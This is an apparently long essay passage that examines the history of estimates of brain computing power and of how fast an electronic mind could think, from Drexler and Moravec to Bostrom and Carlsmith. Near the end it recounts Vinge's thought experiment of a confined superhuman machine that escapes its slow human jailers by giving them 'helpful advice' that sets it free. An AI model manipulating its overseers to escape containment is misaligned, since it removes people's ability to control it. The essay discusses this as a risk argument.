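15,000,000 ÷ (50 × 4,186) ≈ 72 °C

Water that enters at 20 °C leaves at 92 °C if the tons are metric, or at 99 °C if they are American tons of 907 kilograms. The second figure fits Drexler's description of the outflow as boiling-hot. If the block drew 20 megawatts, the same flow in metric tons would leave at about 116 °C, but the high pressure he specified for the pipe would keep it liquid.

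His figure of ten seconds for the engineer's year also holds up, provided the machine works without stopping. Ten seconds at a million times normal speed is 10 million seconds, or 2,778 hours, which makes 347 eight-hour days. An ordinary working year of 250 days has only 2,000 hours, which the block would finish in 7.2 seconds. But a faithful copy of a brain might need sleep and time off. If it kept an engineer's hours, a year's work would span a full calendar year for the machine, or about 32 seconds of real time.

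The block uses 42 kilowatt-hours in ten seconds. Drexler put the cost of this electricity at about a dollar, but at five cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American factories paid in 1986, it would be about two dollars. The error hardly matters, because he was comparing the cost with a salary of tens of thousands of dollars.

Drexler acknowledged that the need for experiments would slow the machine down, because design work involves more than thinking. Later authors who repeated the millionfold figure faced the same objection.

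### Whether heat rises only in proportion to speed

Drexler assumed that a millionfold gain in speed would produce a millionfold increase in heat. Speeding up an existing chip usually increases its heat output by a larger factor than its speed, because a faster clock also needs a higher voltage. If doubling the clock rate takes 20 percent more voltage, the power rises by a factor of 2.9.

But the block is not a brain with its clock turned up. It is a different device, designed for its full speed from the start. His assumption really amounts to saying that an electronic synapse working at that speed would use no more energy per pulse than a biological one. If each neuron fires once per second, a brain's synapses handle 86 trillion pulses per second, and the block's would handle a million times as many:

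15 megawatts ÷ (8.6 × 10¹⁹ per second) ≈ 0.17 picojoules per pulse

That is nearly 60 million times the thermodynamic minimum that von Neumann calculated, so that limit does not rule out Drexler's figure. Nvidia's H100 uses about 1.4 picojoules for one multiplication and one addition. At that rate the block's work would take about 170,000 chips and 120 megawatts, only eight times Drexler's figure. The electricity for a year of engineering would still cost less than 20 dollars at his 1986 prices. The estimate depends on the assumed firing rate and on the generous assumption that one multiplication and one addition do the work of a synapse.

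A machine built from 170,000 chips would be too large to run a million times faster than a brain. Signals between distant regions of a human brain take 20 to 30 milliseconds, so the machine would have to deliver them in 20 to 30 nanoseconds. In 20 nanoseconds a signal in a copper cable covers 3 metres. Neighbouring neurons take 1.4 milliseconds from spike to spike, so their counterparts in the machine would have to be within about 20 centimetres of each other, even if switching took no time. A data centre tens of metres long cannot meet these limits, however many chips it holds. The millionfold gain is based on conduction speed, so the builder would have to pack all the heat into a small space to achieve it.

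Drexler chose the size of a coffee mug, but a sphere 3 metres across would also satisfy the limit for long connections. The table compares these two sizes with a brain and with current hardware, taking the mug to be 8 centimetres wide and 10 high.

| | Power | Volume | Watts per cubic centimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 watts | 1,200 cm³ | 0.02 |
| Nvidia's liquid-cooled rack of 2024 | About 120 kilowatts | About 1.5 m³ | 0.08 |
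| Drexler's machine as a 3-metre sphere | 15 megawatts | 14 m³ | 1 |
| Silicon of one H100 | 700 watts | 0.6 cm³ | 1,100 |
| Drexler's block | 15 megawatts | 500 cm³ | 30,000 |

The block gives off about 27 times as much heat per unit volume as the bare silicon of an H100, and nearly 400,000 times as much as a rack of those chips with their cooling and wiring. The sphere needs only about 13 times the density of the rack.

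The block itself could plausibly be cooled, even at 30,000 watts per cubic centimetre, because heat leaves through surfaces and a honeycomb has a lot of surface. If channels a tenth of a millimetre wide take up half the volume, their walls have a total area of 10 square metres, and each square centimetre has to shed 150 watts. An H100 sheds about 86 watts per square centimetre. In 1981 David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease at Stanford removed 790 watts per square centimetre from a piece of silicon with water in microscopic channels. The water in Drexler's block would flow at 20 metres per second, and driving it would take a pressure of roughly 80 atmospheres, which sapphire can withstand. The pumps would use less than half a megawatt.

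Nobody can make the block. Ten square metres is the area of about 12,000 H100s, so lining the channels with present-day circuits would fall well short of the 170,000 H100s that the work requires. Factories can't line the channels anyway, because chipmakers print circuits on flat wafers and can stack only a limited number of layers.

### The factory that the block needs

Drexler called existing manufacturing, from flint axes to silicon chips, "bulk technology", because it moves atoms in huge numbers without controlling each one. A transistor of the mid-1980s still contained trillions of atoms. He proposed a "molecular technology" that would put individual atoms and molecules where the designer wanted them. His evidence that this was possible came from living cells, where ribosomes build proteins one unit at a time, following instructions copied from DNA. He thought engineers would first learn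 to design proteins, then use them as the motors, bearings and arms of machines that could build with tougher materials.

The ribosome is good evidence for programmable machines of molecular size, but much weaker evidence that the block could be built. A ribosome strings together one family of soft molecules in water, while Drexler needed machines that could build hard crystal, wires and switches to order. In 1986 biochemists could not predict how a long natural protein would fold. They have since become good at this and at designing new proteins, the first steps on his route, but no one has built the general-purpose assembler that those steps were meant to lead to.

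Scientists have argued over whether anyone could build such a device. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, attacked the idea in an exchange of letters with Drexler published in 2003. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, maintained that Smalley had refuted only the self-copying "nanobots" of popular fiction. By then Drexler had dropped his own earlier idea that tiny self-copying machines were needed. He favoured desktop factories, which he thought could make their own weight in products within hours. At that rate, a 10-kilogram factory could produce several of the mug-sized blocks in a day, since the sapphire in each would weigh about a kilogram.

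Drexler took more comfort from a 2006 review by the National Research Council, which Congress had requested. The committee examined his technical case and found that quantities such as error rates, speed and energy efficiency "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". Drexler presented this as an informed judgement after twenty years of confusion. It is milder than Smalley's judgement, but it still leaves the factory unproven, and the committee called for experiments.

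Known physics permits the signal speeds, the energy per pulse and the flow of cooling water that the thinking machine would need. But the calculations cannot show that a factory could arrange 86 trillion synapses correctly, or that a copy would think if it reproduced only the parts its makers had noticed. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in his foreword to the book that looking far ahead is like building a "very tall and slender tower of reasoning", and praised Drexler for supporting each important argument in several ways. The case for a mind a million times faster is strong for switches and wires but much weaker at higher levels of organization. Engineers have since built electronic neurons that run thousands of times faster than real ones, but no one has built a brain from them.

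Bulk technology has advanced much further than the book's contrast between bulk and molecular technology suggested. A transistor in an H100 occupies a space containing only tens of millions of atoms, and an ordinary gate now switches faster than the experimental devices on which Drexler based his ratio. He noted in 2006 that computing power had grown 10,000-fold since the first edition, but that machine intelligence still needed new ideas. Copying a brain would not have required such ideas, but nobody had the means to do it.

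## Moravec's measure of total computing power, 1988 and 1998

Drexler compared the components of brains and computers and concluded that an electronic copy of a brain could think a million times faster than a person. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, instead compared how much computation a whole brain and a whole computer do per second. By his measure, the computers of the 1980s were far less powerful than a brain, although their components already switched about a million times faster than neurons.

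Moravec came to the question through his work on robot vision. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) estimated that human vision applies 10,000 simple operations per second to images of a million points each. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories at the time, took 160 seconds to apply one operation to one such image, so it was too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. In *Mind Children* (1988), he extended the comparison to the whole brain.

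### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec started with the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because programmers already had software that did a similar job. Its 100 million or so neurons feed about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell reports on one small patch of the image, for example on whether the patch contains an edge or something moving, about ten times per second. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, put the cost of one such report at 100 computer instructions or more. Matching the retina therefore takes

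1,000,000 cells × 10 reports per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). That was about the power of the Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer.

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up his figure for the retina. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but, by his figures, 100,000 times the volume. In 1988 he chose 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10 million MIPS. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he used volume alone and got 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalled scaling the 1988 estimate by neuron count, but that would have given only 1 million MIPS.

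Moravec defended the use of volume in an exchange with critics, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998). Evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same amount of material and energy, so he expected it to get as much computation as possible from each unit of volume. One neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

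The argument is reasonable, but the volumes are wrong. Moravec gave the retina an area of less than one square centimetre and a thickness of half a millimetre. A human retina covers about 11 square centimetres and is about a quarter of a millimetre thick on average, giving it a volume of roughly 0.27 cubic centimetres. The brain, at Moravec's 1,500 cubic centimetres, is only about 5,500 times as large.

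| How the brain compares with the retina | Ratio | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 1,000 | 1 million MIPS |
| Volume, with the retina's actual size | 5,500 | 5.5 million MIPS |
| Compromise of 1988 | 10,000 | 10 million MIPS |
| Volume, with Moravec's figures of 1998 | 100,000 | 100 million MIPS |

Moravec later counted only the layers that process the image and left out the light receptors. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found, quotes this version, in which the circuitry weighs 0.02 grams and the brain 75,000 times as much. But a layer a tenth of a millimetre thick, spread over 11 square centimetres, weighs about 0.11 grams, which reduces the ratio to 14,000. With this ratio, Moravec's method gives a figure closer to his 1988 estimate than to his better-known 1998 estimate.

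### Fast switches and weak computers

In *After Life*, Moravec wrote that neurons switch less than a thousand times per second, while computer components switch billions of times per second. But he calculated that the brain still does about a million times as much work as a typical desk computer.

Both can be true because a desk computer of the 1980s sent every instruction through a single processor, which completed perhaps ten million per second, while the retina works on a million patches of the image simultaneously. In 1998 Moravec estimated that each neuron was equivalent to only 1,000 instructions per second, a tiny amount for a processor, but he multiplied this by 100 billion neurons to get 100 trillion instructions per second. A single processor that completed one instruction per clock cycle would need a clock rate of 100,000 gigahertz to match that total. At 5.7 gigahertz, it would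 take about 17,500 such processors.

Von Neumann had made a similar comparison in 1949 and found the brain ahead of a large computer by a factor of 200. But he counted switching actions without knowing how many a useful result requires. Moravec avoided this problem by starting from the result. He told one critic that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

The brain's lead over computers applies only to the kind of work brains do. Moravec also estimated how fast a person can do a computer's job, following instructions and doing arithmetic by hand, and got less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction per second. A desktop computer was already at least ten million times faster than a person at that job. His figure of 100 million MIPS is what a general-purpose computer would need to do the brain's job, and he thought such a machine may need ten or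 more times the resources of one built for a single task.

### The speed of a transferred mind

*Mind Children* also describes how a person might move into a computer. A robot surgeon scans the brain layer by layer, replaces each layer with a program that behaves the same way, and removes the tissue. Afterwards the computer has a control labelled "speed". In *After Life*, the control starts at "slow" to keep the program in step with the remaining brain. Turning it to "fast" lets the person think and react "a thousand times faster". The same factor had appeared in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986).

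Moravec did not derive the factor of a thousand in either article. He gave a physical reason for only one speedup, and it did not involve neurons or transistors. He wrote that a mind running on a neutron star would be a million times faster, because nuclear reactions are about a million times faster than chemical ones.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power can be used to calculate how fast a computer could run a mind, though he did not do so. The acceleration factor, simulated time divided by real time, can be no higher than the computer's power divided by the power needed to keep pace with the brain. By the 1988 figures, a Cray 2 would run a mind at a ten-thousandth of normal speed, taking 2 hours and 47 minutes to simulate one second of thought. A thousandfold speedup would need ten million Cray 2s. The waiting computer in the story is only "human equivalent", so the speed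 control would do nothing unless the computer had a thousandfold reserve of power.

Moravec found that the cost of computing fell a thousandfold every twenty years. If that trend continued and a personal computer could run a mind at normal speed in 2030, as he expected, one in 2050 could run it a thousand times faster.

Total computing power is not enough if the steps have to happen in order, because each step must also be fast. For Moravec's thousandfold speedup, the average delay between one neuron's spike and the next neuron's would have to shrink from 1.4 milliseconds to 1.4 microseconds. That leaves about 8,000 ticks of a 5.7-gigahertz clock to update each neuron and pass on the result, which is tight for a large machine but not obviously impossible. Drexler's millionfold speedup would leave 8 ticks, so Moravec's figure is much easier to defend with ordinary chips, even though he gave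 no argument for it.

### Counting synapses instead of results

Other authors estimated the brain's total power from its parts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did so in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998). He assumed 100 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse, and 5 bits per signal:

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He put this at 10¹⁷ operations per second and treated it as an approximate upper limit. He thought the true value could be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together so that their signal stands out from the noise. He used Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴, a thousand times smaller, as the low estimate.

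Most of the gap between Bostrom's and Moravec's figures comes from the firing rate. At the cortex's average of about one spike per second, Bostrom's result falls to 2.5 × 10¹⁵. With 86 billion neurons and 1,000 inputs each, it falls to 4.3 × 10¹⁴, only four times Moravec's figure.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil also counted connections. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he multiplied 100 trillion of them by 200 calculations per second, and his estimate shrinks in the same way if the firing rate is lower. Anders Sandberg, commenting on Moravec's paper, assumed 100 spikes per second and counted the links between cortical columns, groups of about 100 neurons that he treated as single units.

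| What the estimate counts | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Switching events in the brain (Moravec, early 1970s) | 10¹² |
| Retina, with the compromise factor (Moravec, 1988) | 10¹³ |
| Retina, scaled by volume (Moravec, 1998) | 10¹⁴ |
| Spikes between cortical columns (Sandberg, 1998) | 10¹⁶ |
| Calculations at connections (Kurzweil) | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bits arriving at synapses (Bostrom, 1998) | 10¹⁷ |

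The most thorough review is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer in FLOP/s (additions or multiplications of two numbers per second). One method adds up the computation needed to model neurons and synapses in enough detail to reproduce what a person can do, and it gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Another scales up from a function that computers can already perform, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software. This is ten times Moravec's 1998 figure and a hundredth of Bostrom's.

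Carlsmith's third method uses physics to set an upper limit. At the thermodynamic minimum energy per bit that von Neumann calculated, a brain using 20 watts can erase no more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. This limit is so far above the other estimates that it rules out very little.

The last method compares how fast the brain and supercomputers can pass messages through a large network. The research group AI Impacts made this comparison in 2015. The usual benchmark for computers, Graph500, measures how many links a machine follows per second while searching a network. Counting each spike that arrives at a synapse as following one link, the group estimated that the brain follows 18 to 640 trillion links per second. With 86 trillion synapses and one spike per second, the figure is 86 trillion. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, passed that rate in late 2020 with 103 trillion. Supercomputers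 had reached 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second fifteen years earlier, so they caught up with the brain much later in communication than in arithmetic.

Drexler returned to the subject in 2019 with a comparison like Moravec's. A good speech-recognition program needed about a billion operations per second, and he assumed that the same task occupies about a thousandth of the brain. The whole brain would then be equivalent to about 10¹² operations per second, the same as Moravec's first and lowest estimate. The result depends directly on the assumed fraction, which is hard to measure because the brain areas involved in hearing speech also do other things.

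### Objections to the retina method

Moravec called the step from the retina to the brain a "risky extrapolation" in his essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. Sandberg objected that the retina is highly optimised, unusually regular and has to be flat to do its job, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute far more in the same volume. He also thought that Moravec should have scaled by the number of neurons, and that the estimate "may be one or two orders of magnitude too small" as a result. But the brain has fewer than 100,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so this correction would lower the estimate.

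Moravec agreed that the retina is atypical and said he would have used another structure if anyone had written programs that did that structure's work. He said the bias could go either way, and that evolution may have put more computation into the retina than into ordinary brain tissue because vision is important and a retina must be thin and transparent. Bostrom similarly expected more redundancy in the cortex than in a simple, heavily used circuit like the retina.

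Moravec also assumed that the retina does little more than detect edges and motion. Neuroscientists have since identified more than 30 types of ganglion cell in mice, some of which respond only to movement in one direction or to an approaching object. A hundred instructions may be too few to compute the output of such a cell. Using a larger number would raise the estimate, while correcting the retina's area would lower it.

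Neurons may also do more than a simple switch can. Paul Hughes, another commentator, thought that structures inside each cell could raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had not based his estimate on neurons. A program that produces the same output as the retina has matched whatever the cells do internally. This is a strong answer for the retina, but it applies to the rest of the brain only if cells there are no more complicated for their size than those in the retina.

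Simulating a cell's machinery can take vastly more computing power than reproducing its function. A Physics Forums discussion of Moravec's question quotes John Stevens, who wrote in *Byte* in 1985 that a Cray would need at least several minutes to simulate 10 milliseconds of one retinal nerve cell's activity. If it took three minutes, the simulation would run 18,000 times slower than the cell, and simulating ten million such cells in real time would take 180 billion Crays, whereas Moravec estimated that one Cray 2 could reproduce the function of the whole retina.

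The branching dendrites of cortical neurons make the gap harder to dismiss. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to predict when a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this accurately. If every detail of that behaviour matters to thought, the brain's computing power could be far above Carlsmith's range. But artificial networks of much simpler units can recognise pictures and write text, which suggests that many abilities don't depend on such detail.

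A count of operations per second also leaves out the time spent moving data, in brains as well as in computers. Moravec encountered this problem in 1992, when he tried to run a robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. He arranged the work in half a dozen ways, but the processors lost so much time exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of the whole machine, compared with 20 MIPS from his desktop computer.

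### When the hardware arrived

The forecasts of raw computing power did well. The first two rows below come from *Mind Children*, the fourth from Moravec's 1998 paper, and the other two from Bostrom.

| Forecast, in operations per second | First reached by |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | Virginia Tech's cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers, about $6 million, by 2004 |
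| 10¹³ in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030 | Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, $699, in 2017 |
| 10¹⁴ in the fastest supercomputers, 2004–2008 | IBM's Blue Gene/L, in 2005 |
| 10¹⁴ in a $1,000 home computer before 2030 | Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, $1,999, in 2025 |
| 10¹⁷ in the fastest supercomputers, 2015–2024 | IBM's Summit, in 2018 |

Allowing for inflation, the RTX 5090's 2025 price of $1,999 is about $1,000 in 1998 money, though the rest of the computer costs extra. With 16-bit numbers, which are precise enough for most neural networks, Nvidia's $699 RTX 3080 had already passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2020. These cards reach such rates only when thousands of arithmetic units perform the same operation on different data. Finding edges in an image is that kind of work, so the comparison with the retina is fair. The RTX 5090 has 21,760 units, each of which can do one multiplication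 and one addition per clock cycle, at about 2.4 gigahertz. Faster clocks contributed little to the growth in computing power in the later years.

Moravec's forecast of memory failed. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes, and observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for every instruction per second. By that ratio, a $1,000 machine as fast as the brain should also have had as much memory. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about a three-thousandth of that, and 100 terabytes of fast memory would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Bostrom expected speed to be the bottleneck, but only because he assumed 100 signals per second at each synapse. At one signal per second, memory is at least as serious a limit.

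The card's speed also depends on how fast it can move data. A language model with 175 billion adjustable numbers performs about 350 billion operations for each word or part of a word. At 105 trillion operations per second, the card could produce 300 words or parts of words per second. But it has to read all the model's numbers from memory each time, at 1.8 terabytes per second. Even if they fitted into its memory at one byte each, it could produce only about 10 words or parts of words per second for a single user. When the card serves many users at once, it can use each reading of the numbers for all of them, but no single answer arrives sooner.

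Computers that reached Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power did not immediately match people. In 2004, when supercomputers had passed his 1988 estimate, no vehicle finished the American government's 142-mile desert race for driverless cars, and the best covered about 7 miles. By 2020 language models could write fluent text but still failed at much ordinary reasoning. Present-day AI systems write software and prove difficult theorems, but the strongest run on many chips in data centres, and robots remain less reliable than people at handling unfamiliar objects.

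Moravec had predicted some of this order. In 1998 he compared growing computer power to a flood that had covered arithmetic long ago, had just reached chess and theorem proving, and would reach movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction last. Mathematics did come before manual skill, but conversation came much earlier than he expected.

He also saw part of the reason why human-level hardware was not enough. He wrote that learning could take place on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the machines that would later use the results. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. A computer running at Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about a century to do that, and one a thousand times as powerful would need about five weeks.

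The economist Robin Hanson doubted that computing power set the pace of AI. He argued that Moravec's examples of progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that other researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing. Those researchers worked instead on problems where programs seemed to lack knowledge. Moravec answered that most human knowledge is unconscious and takes enormous computing power to use. Language models largely support his view, because they acquire knowledge by processing huge amounts of text, but they also needed new methods and more text than any laboratory had in 1998.

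Newer forecasts consider the computation needed for training as well as the brain's computing power. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report, also written for Open Philanthropy in 2020, put human-level AI around the 2050s. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) judged that most of her premises had held up but that the date now looked about twenty years too late. One possible cause is her assumption about how efficiently AI uses computation. According to a comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, she took AI methods to be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. This criticism doesn't affect Carlsmith's range for the brain, because it concerns how much computing a program needs to match a brain.

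That amount has fallen a long way in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. Moravec rated it at 3 million MIPS, based on 16,000 instructions per position. That was a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took how evenly the two played as support for the retina estimate. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second.

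## The millionfold claim from Kurzweil to Bostrom, 1999 to 2014

Moravec compared total computing power, and by that measure the computers of 1998 were still far behind the brain. Over the next sixteen years, several widely read authors returned to comparing the speed of individual components. They set the few hundred actions a neuron can perform per second against the speed of electronics, and got ratios between one million and ten million. Drexler had spent much of a chapter arguing from such a ratio to a mind that thinks a million times faster, but these later authors often took only a paragraph.

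### Four versions of the ratio

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil called neural circuits "excruciatingly slow". He put their speed at 200 calculations per second for each connection, the same figure he used to estimate the brain's total power. A desktop processor of 1999 ran at about 600 million clock cycles per second, three million times that rate. Kurzweil expected a machine with human-level intelligence to overtake people quickly, because it would also have a computer's speed, exact memory and ability to share what it had learned.

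In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that basic neural transactions are "several million times slower than contemporary electronic circuits". He also compared nerve signals at 100 metres per second with electronic signals at close to the speed of light, 300 million metres per second, which gives a ratio of three million. Both speeds are too high, as Drexler's were, but the errors roughly cancel in the ratio.

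The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote a foreword to the 2000 edition of von Neumann's book. Von Neumann had put neurons at 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than tubes and transistors, and the Churchlands thought the gap had become much wider. They gave neurons a "clock frequency" of at most about 100 hertz, while the newest desktop computers ran at almost 1,000 megahertz:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000,000

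Despite the desktop's faster clock, they calculated that the brain does more total work. Its 100 trillion synapses, each active 100 times per second, perform 10¹⁶ operations per second, compared with 10⁹ for the desktop. The brain's lead in total work was therefore a factor of ten million, the same as the desktop's lead in clock rate.

The Churchlands then imagined a machine with both advantages, a parallel network of electronic neurons that would run about a million times faster than a biological one. A "synapse-for-synapse electronic duplicate" of a person's brain could then get through a year's thought in thirty seconds and a seventy-year life in half an hour. At exactly a million times faster, the year would take 31.6 seconds and the lifetime 37 minutes. The only reason they gave for the speedup was that the components would be electronic instead of biochemical. They did not explain why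 a ten-millionfold difference in clock speed became a millionfold speedup.

Yudkowsky (2006) started from physical limits. He was then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and was drafting a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the collection that Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) edited. The fastest neurons, he wrote, fire 1,000 times per second, and the fastest axons conduct at 150 metres per second, one two-millionth of the speed of light. He put the energy of one synaptic operation at 15,000 attojoules (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules), against a thermodynamic minimum of 0.003. If a brain ran a million times faster on the same power, each operation could use

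15,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.015 attojoules

which is still five times the minimum. Its signals would have to travel at half the speed of light. He concluded that physics allows a millionfold speedup without shrinking the brain or cooling it.

That is a sound argument about what is possible, but it tells us little about what engineers can build. An H100 uses about 90 million times as much energy for one multiplication and one addition as this budget allows. A builder could accept a far larger power supply, as Drexler did, but would then have to remove the heat.

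Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compared a neuron's peak speed of about 200 hertz with a microprocessor's 2 gigahertz, a ratio of ten million. His 1998 paper had used total processing power. In 2014 he first used the slowness of neurons to support a version of the hundred-step rule, which says that the brain can perform little more than a hundred successive operations in a second.

Bostrom also defined "speed superintelligence", a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but faster by several powers of ten. His simplest example was a brain emulation, a program that reproduces a particular brain's activity neuron by neuron. At 10,000 times normal speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, since a thousand years divided by a million is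 8.8 hours. He did not claim that an emulation would run ten million times faster than a person, although readers can easily take the clock ratio to mean that.

### From faster parts to a faster mind

These authors shared an argument that none of them set out in full:

1. Electronic parts act R times faster than neurons.
2. The computation that a brain performs can run on those parts, with one electronic action for each successive neural action.
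3. Nothing else in the machine, such as wiring, memory or heat, uses up the time saved.
4. Therefore the mind runs R times faster.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The table shows how each author supported them.

| | Faster parts | Same computation | No other delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Rate of neural calculations | Argued at length, from brain scanning and models of brain regions | Signal speed |
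| The Churchlands | Clock rates | Assumed, with a warning | Not discussed |
| Yudkowsky | Firing rates | Assumed | Signal speed and energy |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Clock rates | Argued, from brain emulation | Signal speed |

All four argued that electronic parts are faster than neurons, which hardly anyone disputes. Their neural rates range from 100 to 1,000 per second, and the 338 per second that Wang and colleagues measured in fast-spiking human cells is within that range. This tenfold disagreement about neurons matters much less than the assumption that one electronic action can replace one neural action.

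At Bostrom's ratio of ten million, the machine has one clock tick to do everything a neuron does in 5 milliseconds. A neuron with 1,000 inputs has to weigh and add all of them. The table shows how the ratio changes at 2 gigahertz if a multiplication, an addition, or a combined multiplication and addition each takes one tick.

| What the machine does for each neural step | Time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
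| One tick | 0.5 ns | 10 million |
| Multiplies 1,000 inputs at once, then adds them in a tree | 5.5 ns | 900,000 |
| The same, after one access to main memory | 106 ns | 47,000 |
| Multiplies and adds the inputs one at a time | 500 ns | 10,000 |
| Does that for 1,000 neurons in turn | 0.5 ms | 10 |

The Churchlands' million is close to the figure in the second row, so their unexplained factor of ten is about right for a machine that never waits for inputs. But that machine needs 1,000 multipliers for each of 86 billion neurons, which is the total in four billion RTX 5090 graphics cards. With fewer multipliers, it must process the neurons in turn, and the speedup disappears quickly. The speedup of 10,000, which writers were arguing over in 2025, needs a thousandth of the multipliers, but it also assumes that the inputs are ready when the circuit needs them.

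All these rows rest on the assumption that a neuron adds up weighted inputs. The Churchlands themselves warned against relying on this. In the paragraph after the one on the duplicate brain, they wrote that in network models, synapses are tiny multipliers and only firing rates are assumed to carry information. They called these models, which show little of the variety of real synapses and neurons, "at best, crude approximations" that might turn out to be as mistaken as the old idea that the brain is mainly digital.

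They did not apply the warning to their own estimate, though it is directly relevant. If a neural step involves a hundred times more computation than the models assume, and the extra work must happen in sequence, a millionfold speedup falls to 10,000-fold. If the extra work can run in parallel, the speedup stays the same but the machine must be larger.

Estimates of that extra work differed enormously. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described a 1992 workshop at the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. By his account, one minority put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Another minority suspected that single neurons were far more capable than most people believed, in which case the hardware might be short by a factor of ten billion.

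### Kurzweil's account of von Neumann

Kurzweil wrote a foreword to the 2012 edition of von Neumann's book, and anyone who reads it first will see an early version of Kurzweil's position in von Neumann's text. Some of the foreword is accurate. Kurzweil wrote that neurons perform about a hundred calculations per second, which fits von Neumann's figures. He was also right that von Neumann expected the brain to make up for slow parts by using them all at once.

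In his book, von Neumann inferred from the low precision of nerve signals that the brain computes in short chains of steps. He timed no human decision, but Kurzweil credited him with an argument from reaction times that is Feldman and Ballard's. In Kurzweil's account, von Neumann reasoned that people decide too quickly, and neurons compute too slowly, for the brain to use long sequential methods. Kurzweil's example was a third baseman who decides in a fraction of a second where to throw the ball. The Churchlands had made a smaller version of the same mistake when they wrote that von Neumann inferred the short chains from slowness and inaccuracy together.

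Kurzweil also wrote that von Neumann used Turing's work to conclude that a computer can simulate a brain. But von Neumann applied Turing's work to the brain to support his suggestion that mathematics is a secondary language. The conclusion about simulation is Kurzweil's own, and it is a reasonable extension if everything relevant in the brain is computable.

The most misleading passage concerns von Neumann's purpose. Kurzweil wrote that von Neumann prepared the lectures because he was confident that both the hardware and the software of human intelligence would eventually exist. In his introduction, von Neumann gave a different main aim. He suspected that a mathematical study of the nervous system would change how people understand mathematics and logic.

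Kurzweil gave von Neumann too little credit when he wrote that nobody in von Neumann's time knew that learning creates and destroys connections between neurons. Von Neumann could not have known this, but he discussed the possibility, including the idea that an axon might stop working after long disuse.

The foreword also contains a difficulty for the millionfold argument. Kurzweil wrote that computers can simulate the brain's parallelism because they are so much faster at serial work. That is true, but using the speed advantage to save components, as Good did in 1962, leaves none of it for thinking faster. Kurzweil estimated that simulating a brain's functions would take about 10¹⁶ operations per second, which he expected to cost $1,000 early in the 2020s. That would run a mind at normal speed, so a millionfold speedup would take 10²² operations per second. The $699 graphics card of 2020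 reached about a hundredth of Kurzweil's figure.

### Vinge's fast dog

If all the premises hold and the machine thinks a million times faster than a person, how much more could it do?

In a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge argued against Drexler's view that people could confine a superhuman machine and still use its results safely. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over several years of the prisoner's time, he thought, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set the prisoner free. Three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for the jailers, long enough to read perhaps one page of the advice.

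Vinge called this kind of fast thinker "weakly superhuman". Strong superhumanity, he wrote, would take more than turning up the clock speed of a human-equivalent mind:

> Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?

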